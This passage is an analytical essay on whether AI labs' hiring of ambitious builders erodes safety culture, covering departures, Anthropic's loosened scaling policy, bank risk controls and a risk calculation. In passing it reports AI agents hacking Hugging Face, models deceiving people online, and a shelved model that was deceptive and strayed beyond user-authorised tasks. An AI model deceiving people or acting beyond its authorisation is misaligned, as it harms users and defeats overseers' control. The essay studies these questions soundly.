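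The culture question is a flawed test because a candidate loses nothing by giving the right answer, and a job at Anthropic pays very well. Fore reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, excluding shares, and says that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if "your salary goes up by $200,000". On those figures, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of getting the better job by two percentage points. Much of this coaching probably covers technical interviews, but someone who will pay thousands of dollars to practise coding problems will presumably also read about the culture question, which is free.

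An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of applicants are committed to the company's mission. The final column gives the share of committed people among those who pass the interview.

| Situation | Applicants who are committed | Committed applicants who pass | Other applicants who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is a surprise | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% |
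| Everyone knows the question | 30% | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Everyone knows it, and some committed applicants fail for being frank | 30% | 70% | 80% | 27% |
| Everyone knows it, and the pay attracts more of the others | 10% | 90% | 80% | 11% |

When candidates don't expect the question, the interview nearly doubles the share of committed people among those selected. Once everyone knows the question, the interview does little better than choosing at random, and slightly worse if it also screens out committed people who are frank about money.

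This last problem may be real. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer, they wrote, "didn't seem to like that answer". Plenty of conscientious people would feel the same way as the candidate, and a lab that relies on its engineers to report bad news should be wary of rewarding applicants who say what the interviewer wants to hear.

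Even an honest answer to the stock question would measure greed better than carelessness. Peter Steinberger, who ran OpenClaw at a loss and didn't want to turn it into a huge company, might have answered it very well while shipping code he hadn't read. An engineer who is counting on the shares to pay for a house may be the most careful tester on the team.

Evidence is harder to fake when the candidate has to give something up to provide it. Vendrov's recruiter asked about donating two-thirds of any equity, a commitment that, if kept, costs far more than an interview answer. The question about the moral quandary is also better than the one about the stock, because an interviewer can ask for details and follow up. Perhaps the best evidence is what somebody did before AI paid well. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) takes the fears of a former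 manager, Evan Hubinger, seriously partly because Hubinger worked on these problems for years before there was money in language models. Far fewer than 5,000 people have a record like that.

The stock question could still be a useful warning. A recruit who has agreed that safety might cost them everything can't easily complain later about not being warned, which may make it easier for the founders to hold back a product. The question might also put off a few people who hadn't considered that risk. But neither the recruits nor the founders have yet faced anything like the situation it describes. Axios mentions Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unfettered use of its technology and its decision to limit access to Mythos, but says it isn't clear that either choice reduced overall revenue. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app rose to the top of the US app store charts.

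### The senior hires of 2026

A few recruits get much more scope to change a lab than the thousands who arrive through the normal process. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists some of the most prominent:

- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, joined in May. Karpathy is building a new team for pre-training.
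- Ross Nordeen, a cofounder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also joined in May, as a member of the technical staff working on computing power. Nordeen had previously built supercomputing capacity at Tesla.
- Eric Boyd became head of infrastructure after 17 years at Microsoft, where he had been president of its AI platform and oversaw more than 1,500 people.
- Tim Hughes, who had built data centres at Stack Infrastructure and held senior data centre jobs at Meta, joined in February to secure land, leases and power.

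Having worked at xAI or Tesla isn't enough to identify someone as a risk-tolerant builder, because a former employer's reputation doesn't show what a particular person built or released, or how many checks they skipped. The recruits' statements on arrival don't help either, since people write similar things about almost any new job. Karpathy was excited to "get back to R&D", Nordeen said that he and the Anthropic team "share a similar vision", and Boyd praised a culture "committed to their mission".

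Their roles do show what Anthropic wanted from them. Training bigger models takes chips, buildings, electricity and people who know how to use them, and these four recruits cover all of that. This looks most like the outcome in which the lab builds faster. A head of infrastructure affects how soon the chips are running but has no obvious say in how long the company tests a model.

In research on chip companies, newcomers had more influence in top teams that were small or recently formed. If that is a guide, Karpathy is in the best position to influence colleagues. The people on a new pre-training team will probably pick up its leader's habits. To find out whether those habits are more or less careful than Anthropic's, we would need to know, for example, whether the team stops a training run when a model does something strange, and whether it gets exceptions that longer-serving pre-training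 staff don't.

One early sign about pace is that Anthropic, according to Zarkesh's letter, delayed its next frontier pre-training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. It chose to do this within about half a year of recruiting well-known people for pre-training and computing power. Any new hires who opposed the delay evidently couldn't prevent it. The new hires may have supported it, or the founders may have decided without asking them.

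### Why people have left

Safety disputes have been pushing people out of AI labs since before Anthropic existed. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 largely because of such disputes, and several former employees told Nolan that the founders also didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI had doubled its staff the year before, so newcomers may have contributed to that shift in priorities, but Leike didn't blame them.

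Some resignations are explained too vaguely to count as evidence for either side. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since its formation, left in early 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", although it hinted at tensions inside the company. In a later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that more people had read the letter than expected. The departure of a head of safeguards research is notable, but we can't tell from this whether Sharma was unhappy with the leaders, the colleagues or the whole industry.

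#### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving AI altogether. He had spent three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he accused the companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving models that could threaten human survival.

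In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not say it was fake. He thought researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop technology like this.

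So Coxon blames the race and the companies in it, and doesn't criticize newer colleagues. He was himself a builder who worked on making models more capable, and he had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, but he turned out to be more worried than the lab that hired him. His career fits badly with the usual picture, in which cautious safety researchers lose ground to builders from less careful companies.

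The share prospectus supports part of his charge. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company's leaders set a plan like that. Coxon has kept up the pressure since leaving, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

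Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, responded that "Jacob is correct here" about how seriously staff take the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

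Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what a worried person should do. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how worried a lab's staff are. A lab could lose several worried people while keeping many others who are just as worried but think they can do more good by staying.

#### Joe Benton

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. Coxon's resignation led Benton to write about leaving on September 11, earlier than planned. Benton blames competition, which "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". As evidence of worse to come, Benton cites that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models deceived people on the internet. Benton says this "is not about one particular company", and thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

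Benton describes many colleagues as terrified by the systems they are building, rather than careless. In Benton's account, many safety researchers feel trapped because "other, less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

This fear about replacements is the closest any of these departing employees comes to the argument about recruits, and it concerns people who haven't arrived yet. The fear could also keep cautious people in their jobs. Supporters of hiring builders might like that, since builders learn caution only if they have cautious colleagues. But someone who stays because a replacement would be worse has a reason to stay whatever the lab does, so the lab has little to fear from their objections.

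Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and hoped to show that outside checks on the companies are possible. Anthropic therefore lost a safety researcher, but Benton would still be working on safety. That work might even be more valuable at METR, if the companies let METR see what they are doing.

#### Shaya Zarkesh

Zarkesh, another builder who left over the company's effect on the world, started in research on models that use computers and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh objects mainly to the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead because nobody else can be trusted to lead.

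The letter also gives reasons why this belief is so hard to dislodge. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying it doesn't trust its competitors. If its staff thought better of OpenAI, their own company's speed would be harder to defend, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. People who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh admits to the same motivated reasoning and recognised how strong it was only after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

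While still at the company, Zarkesh described its culture as a kind of "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter. To counter this, Zarkesh urges former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, and wants Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

Zarkesh thinks people have trouble seeing their own biases when they are surrounded by well-meaning colleagues who share them. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that too many newcomers have weakened the culture. If Zarkesh is right, recruits from OpenAI, Google or xAI might help even if they know nothing about safety, because they know people at those companies and may trust some of them. Neither supporters nor opponents of hiring outsiders usually make this argument for it. However, the argument has nothing to do with restraining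 builders, and it would fail if the recruits had left their old employers because they distrusted them too.

Vendrov's memoir gives a small example of how such a culture affects someone with doubts. Within weeks of joining, he suspected that Anthropic's approach to alignment wouldn't scale and that the company wasn't doing what mattered. But he recalls thinking "I can't win any of the arguments", and he decided that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He also found the leaders very responsive to criticism, so nobody seems to have silenced him. Supporters of hiring builders expect clever, well-informed colleagues to argue newcomers out of carelessness, but those colleagues can also argue a newcomer out of a sound objection.

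#### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

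Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and people who work on safety can break those rules too. But such a rule is also an obvious pretext for getting rid of people. The three blame the company, and neither they nor OpenAI has suggested that newer colleagues were involved.

The firings could make OpenAI's staff less cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A researcher who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when unsure.

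### The people who say nothing

None of these departing employees blames risk-tolerant recruits. Coxon and Benton mostly blame the race, Zarkesh blames a belief that the founders and staff share, and the three from OpenAI blame their employer. The worry about newcomers comes mainly from the doubts that Axios' source attributes to Amodei. Both positions are convenient, since a chief executive would rather hear that new staff have the wrong motives than that the strategy is wrong, and somebody who has just quit on principle is unlikely to blame a few bad hires.

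Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh left within a few weeks of one another, three or four months after Karpathy and Nordeen arrived, but none of them mentions new recruits as a reason. That is some evidence against capture, since people driven out by newcomers would probably say so. The timing fits better with the summer's security incidents, which Benton mentions, and with Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

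It is fairly weak evidence, however. Criticising the new people on the next team could end friendships and would be easy to trace, whereas criticising "the race" offends nobody in particular. Confidentiality agreements also discourage details. Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets", so a safety researcher may not know how a new product team decides when to launch. Slow dilution is also hard to notice from inside.

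The leavers we hear from are also very unrepresentative. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year. Ten go because it is too reckless, 20 because its reviews are too slow, and 70 for money, family or a shorter commute. If three of the first ten write essays and newspapers report all three, readers would conclude that the lab was becoming less cautious, even though it had lost twice as many people who wanted fewer checks. Some people do leave for the second reason, as Noam Shazeer did when he first left Google, but engineers who quit over slow reviews rarely make headlines unless they are already famous.

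When someone more cautious than average leaves, the average caution of those who remain falls, even if the person left for family reasons. The effect of one departure is far too small to measure across a company of 5,000, but not in a small team. Suppose a team of ten has an average commitment to safety of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone with a commitment of 1 leaves, the average falls to 0.78, and if the lab replaces them with someone at 0.5, it falls to 0.75. Two or three such changes on a team that reviews launches could alter its decisions.

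The public resignations may speed this up. After Coxon's announcement, Fortune (2026) wrote that some AI company employees were asking former colleagues to consider whether they still wanted to work on the technology. Such an appeal will mostly persuade people who already worry about catastrophe. If enough of them leave, a lab may find it hard to hire for its most important projects, and its leaders may slow down. If only a few leave, the lab will continue at the same speed with fewer objectors inside.

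## Whether written safety commitments hold as the lab changes

A lab that is losing its objectors needs safeguards that work without them. Written rules can restrain builders whom colleagues have failed to persuade. A builder who thinks launch reviews are a waste of time may skip them if nobody objects, but can't release a product if the rules let only the reviewer switch it on. Such a rule also doesn't weaken when the lab hires another thousand people who have never thought about catastrophe.

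A written rule still needs someone independent to enforce it. The financial advisers who picked up misconduct from new colleagues did so even though they all worked under laws against it. A reviewer who reports to the builder, or whose shares will rise after the launch, has an incentive to approve the launch. A rule that binds every engineer may also fail to bind the lab's leaders, because they can rewrite it.

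### Risk managers at American banks

Banks have a similar problem, because their traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose enormous sums. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether powerful risk managers make a difference. The *Journal of Finance* published their paper in 2013. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded:

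- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

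They combined the six measures into one index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from the data so they didn't have to decide which mattered most. Several of the measures cover the risk officer's power, because a bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy regulators and then ignore that officer. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of those banks.

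Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower *tail risk*, which is how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on its worst 5% of trading days. A bank one standard deviation above average on the index, with stronger controls than roughly five-sixths of the others, had tail risk about 10.6% lower than an average bank. If the shares of an otherwise similar average bank fell 10% on those days, this bank's shares fell about 8.9%. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of the crisis effects. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, their estimates range from 5.4% to 13.2%.

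One objection is that cautious banks choose strong controls and would have been safe without them. Some evidence supports this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

Ellul and Yerramilli first addressed the objection by comparing each bank with itself in different years. A bank's tail risk was lower after it had strengthened its controls, which a permanently cautious culture can't explain. But a bank might become more cautious and change both its controls and its bets at once. So they predicted each bank's controls from 2001 onwards using only what other banks of similar size had done between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitudes can't explain what its peers had already done, and the predicted controls still went with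 lower risk. They conclude that changing attitudes can't be the whole explanation, though they think attitudes also matter and that their effect is hard to separate from that of the controls. The test could still mislead if banks of similar size had something else in common, such as closer attention from regulators.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price tended to have stronger risk management, so a company can combine an appetite for risk with strong controls. That is moderately good news for anyone who wants ambitious people to work under strict rules. But banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns only in the crisis, and the study found no link in other years. Shareholders might therefore not reward a lab for strong controls until something goes wrong.

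### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic wrote its own controls and has since loosened the most important one. Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specified the safeguards required for models with certain dangerous abilities. For example, a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse needed ASL-3 safeguards, including security that made it unlikely that anyone other than a government could steal the model.

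Under its policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outran its safeguards. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and stresses that the company was acting unilaterally.

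Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how the promise weakened.

| Version | Date | Position on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic pauses if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The promise remains, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
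| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own |

The change in 2026 was smaller than it looks, because the exception added in 2024 had already made the promise conditional. The main difference is that under version 3, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead, whereas under version 2 it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them.

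Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still commits the company to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically sped up progress. Both situations may be rare. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

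In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which can cover models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress. It kept its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the old rule had done little to restrain the company's leaders.

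### Who changed the promise, and why

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments. So a later recruit led the loosening of an important rule, which looks like one of the signs of capture. But Karnofsky is a poor example of a risk-tolerant builder, because he helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and he worked on the policy rather than on a product.

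He also couldn't change the policy alone. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The published policy doesn't show how the directors voted on version 3.0 or what the trustees advised.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report two further reasons. The old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. And Karnofsky thought that the strongest security standards, meant to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model, were not currently achievable. Firstpost reported that Anthropic,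 in a statement to Business Insider, also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition can't explain the timing of the rewrite, although these reasons fit the view that it drives a lab's decisions. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it wrote that their dangerous models would not excuse its own. Companies usually keep a voluntary promise only while keeping it is less of a burden than breaking it, and by 2026 this promise was closer to burdening Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, but Version 3.0 removed that obligation.

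None of the reasons Anthropic gave concern its new staff, and they would have applied even if it had stopped hiring in 2023. Anthropic also made its first big loosening of the commitments in October 2024, before most of its current employees joined. Growth did contribute to a smaller change in July 2026. Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who have ordinary security clearance, but it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, partly because of "the company's ongoing growth". In a company of 5,000, that could be as few as 4% of staff. The others still get a version with minimal cuts, but fewer people can now check the most sensitive evidence.

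The evidence suggests that the founders, who were responding to competition, were more responsible for the change than the recruited builders were. That conclusion would be different if the builders had lobbied for the change in private, which outsiders wouldn't see.

### Who could object

The trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, which gives it some influence over the RSP. But the policy only requires the board to consult the trustees about changes, so they have no direct veto.

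The trustees have more power over some individual decisions. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. But both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The same argument about competitors led Anthropic to drop its promise. In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, another revision strengthened the rules by giving the trustees the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers.

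Anthropic's employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company has promised not to use employment agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

Anthropic's handling of its own lapses in 2024 shows the weakness of self-enforcement, because the company that broke the rule also judged the breach and relaxed the rule. It admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days late, judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and doubled the time between evaluations from three months to six. It argued, plausibly, that rushed tests were worse.

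A government would be a more independent enforcer. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory tests of whether models pose risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and for the government to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic's later conduct is harder to reconcile with that position. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the company's leaked draft bill would override parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model.

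Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with no binding rules on models the company uses internally. Williams and Freund note that this framework is the one meant to meet Anthropic's legal obligations. If so, the weaker document has more legal force than the stronger one, which remains voluntary.

### What the labs held back in 2026

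Anthropic still held things back after dropping its promise to pause, most clearly when it delayed the release of its Mythos-class models. Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and the company at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. An outside review by Epoch AI (2026), *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So the danger was at least partly real. The delay was also good publicity because it implied that the model was powerful.

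Anthropic's dispute with the US military put a very large customer at risk, though the Claude app's popularity afterwards may have offset some of the loss.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, described a delay to Anthropic's next frontier training run. This delay comes closest to the kind of pause the RSP once promised. Zarkesh was criticising the company, which makes the account more believable. The delay's cost depends on how long it lasted and what Anthropic did with the chips in the meantime. If Anthropic used them to serve paying customers, the delay could have raised revenue for a while.

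OpenAI has also held back a model for a stated safety reason. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI showed this restraint seven months after hiring Peter Steinberger and three months after hiring Noam Shazeer. But releasing a deceptive model would also have been a commercial risk, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

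### Amodei's list and Calvin's

Amodei and Calvin disagreed in October about what Anthropic's whole record showed. Amodei claimed that its costly safety decisions over the past year "far outweigh" the nine items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's examples and agrees that they cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei accepted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. The last column of the table below gives plausible commercial benefits, which needn't have been the motive.

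| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | How it may also have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political risk when AI regulation was very unpopular | Rules can be harder for smaller rivals to meet |
| Strong safeguards against biological weapons | Money, effort and some frustrated users | Lower risk of a disaster that would ruin the company |
| Delaying Mythos | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity for its abilities |
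| The clash with the US military | Possible loss of a major customer | Popularity with consumers |
| Supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China | Lost sales | Controls slow down Chinese competitors |
| Publishing long reports on its models | Staff time and embarrassing findings | Trust from business customers |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A large share of its value | Goodwill around its stock market listing |

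Amodei also listed an essay urging stronger AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported that he has defended the company's proposals as exempting less capable models, which makes the suspicion about regulation weaker than it first seems. The exemption would help a small developer of weaker models, but not a small company trying to reach the frontier.

Four of Calvin's items are about speed: the chip design team, the computing deals, the spending on AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei said all four were ordinary business and predated his call for slower progress. He defended both the compliance framework and the new RSP as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have done better with the draft bill, the letter to Congress and the remark about second place.

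The two lists are mostly compatible. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money or time for safety, while Calvin's shows that in most other ways it is still building more powerful AI as fast as it can. Both would be true of a company that sincerely believed in the race to the top. Amodei's reply about timing is only a partial answer, because a company that calls for slower progress can cancel plans it made earlier.

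### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic held back its best models when most of its staff had been there for a year or less, and OpenAI shelved a model soon after hiring two famous builders. These decisions count against the strongest form of the capture argument, that a lab full of ambitious recruits can no longer hold back a product. A weaker form could still be true, because either lab might have waited longer with different staff.

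Written rules seem to have played little part in delaying Mythos. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability, but Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the RSP had removed all references to cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as an ability under assessment. The company's leaders apparently used their own judgment. This supports the view that founders matter more than recruits, but it also means the restraint could disappear if the founders changed their minds or lost control.

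Rules may have mattered more for staff below the leadership. Anthropic counts the pressure that the RSP put on its teams as one of the policy's successes. Building the ASL-3 protections took work from people across the company who had other priorities, and the policy gave them all a requirement to meet. An engineer didn't have to worry about biological weapons to build a filter that blocked questions about them. Supporters of hiring builders hope rules will work roughly this way, but these rules had the leaders' backing.

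We don't know who argued for or against any of these delays. Anthropic restrained its builders if they wanted to release Mythos in February and were overruled, but not if they asked for the delay because they had seen what the model could do. Anthropic also had a lead of several months when it held Mythos back, so we can infer little from that decision about whether it would delay a release while trailing a rival.

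## Whether the builder would do more harm elsewhere

Hiring builders could make the world less safe even if the lab fully restrains them, because it also changes what happens outside the lab. The company they leave may slow down, replace them or take more risks to catch up. The lab that hires them may also bring dangerous AI closer for everybody, however carefully it behaves.

### Where the builder would have gone

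A builder who turns down a careful lab could join a rival, found a startup or leave AI. People who left labs in 2026 did all three. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that Noam Shazeer joined a rival, Jacob Coxon gave up AI work, and David Silver, an expert in training AI by trial and error, founded a startup, Ineffable Intelligence.

A careful lab does the most good by hiring someone who would otherwise have joined a much less careful lab with a real chance of building the most powerful AI. Hiring that person strengthens the careful lab and weakens the less careful one.

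Most startups can't afford to train frontier models, so hiring a would-be founder usually prevents harm of the kind that families blamed on Character.AI rather than a global catastrophe. The exception is a founder who can raise enough money to create another frontier lab. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and did not estimate it, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the figures.

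If the builder would have left AI, hiring them leaves the field with one more capable builder than it would have had.

### Whether the rival fills the vacancy

Taking a builder from a rival achieves little if the rival can easily replace them. Philosophers call this *replaceability*. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies the concept to careers. If an altruist turns down a high-paying Wall Street job, somebody else will take it, so the altruist may do better to take the job and donate much of the pay. A critic writing for Oxford's Uehiro Centre objected that the people who packaged mortgages into securities did more harm than all their earnings could have repaired.

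80,000 Hours had promoted the replaceability argument, but its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warned against relying on it too much. According to the article, replaceability shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than it appears, and half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. An employer may also fail to fill the job at the same salary, and its first choice is often much better than its second. That gap is probably larger for someone like Shazeer than for an ordinary engineer.

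The case for hiring builders away from a rival depends on their being hard to replace, because otherwise the rival loses little. But a builder who is that hard to replace will also make a big difference at the careful lab, for better or worse, so the lab can't consistently count the rival's loss as large while dismissing the builder's influence on its own culture.

If the rival replaces the builder by hiring from a third lab, that lab then has a vacancy too, and the chain may end only when someone joins from outside AI. Poaching can therefore increase the number of people working in AI, even when every hire looks like a transfer.

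### Calculating the net effect

A simple calculation can combine these effects. Suppose one lab will build the *decisive system*, the AI whose safety determines whether there is a catastrophe. Lab A is the careful lab, and Lab B is the rival that loses the builder.

- **wA** is A's chance of building the decisive system.
- **rA** and **rB** are the risks of catastrophe if A or B builds it.
- **d** is the chance of building it that the hire moves from B to A, after both labs have filled their vacancies.
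- **e** is the amount by which the hire raises A's risk, for example by weakening its standards.
- **c** is any risk the hire adds by speeding up the whole field.

The hire changes the total risk by

d(rA − rB) + (wA + d)e + c

The first part is the benefit of moving some of the chance to a safer lab. The second is the harm of making A less safe, which applies to all of A's chance, including the chance it already had.

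If rA is 10%, rB is 20%, wA is 30% and d is 2 percentage points, the first part is −0.2 points. If the hire doesn't speed up the field, the benefit vanishes when 0.32e equals 0.2 points, which means e is 0.625 points. That is a rise in A's risk from 10% to 10.625%, far too small for anyone to measure.

| Change to the example | Rise in A's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 points |
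| B's risk is 40% | 1.875 points |
| B's risk is 12% | 0.125 points |
| The hire moves 4 points of chance | 1.18 points |
| The hire moves half a point | 0.16 points |
| A starts with a 10% chance | 1.67 points |
| A starts with a 60% chance | 0.32 points |
| Speeding up the field adds 0.1 points of risk | 0.31 points |

A lab deciding whether to hire someone should worry most about what the person will do to its own standards, and less about how risky its rival is. Each extra point of risk at A adds 0.32 points to the total, whereas each extra point at B adds only 0.02 points to the benefit of the hire. A one-point increase in A's risk therefore cancels the benefit from a 16-point difference between the labs.

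The difference between rA and rB determines whether the hire has any benefit. It is also the hardest number to know, because nobody can measure either risk. If A is wrong about being the safer lab, the hire does harm even if it doesn't weaken A's standards.

The table implies that the more likely A already is to build the decisive system, the more it has to lose from a small decline in its standards. Hiring a brilliant but careless recruit is therefore riskier for a careful lab in the lead than for a careful lab in fourth place.

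A d of 2 points would be a huge effect for one person. In Gan's model, a lab tied with two rivals would need to gain a lead of slightly more than a month to raise its chance of winning the commercial prize by that much. For an ordinary engineer, d might be a thousandth of that. The break-even rise in risk would also shrink, to about a third of d, so the same test applies to every hire. For the same reason, a lab can't excuse thousands of slightly careless hires by saying that each one is unimportant.

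Speeding up the field could easily outweigh everything else. At the racing speed in Gan's model, a month's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. That scenario is much more dangerous than the example here, but even if a month mattered only a tenth as much, building the decisive system a month earlier would cancel the whole 0.2-point benefit.

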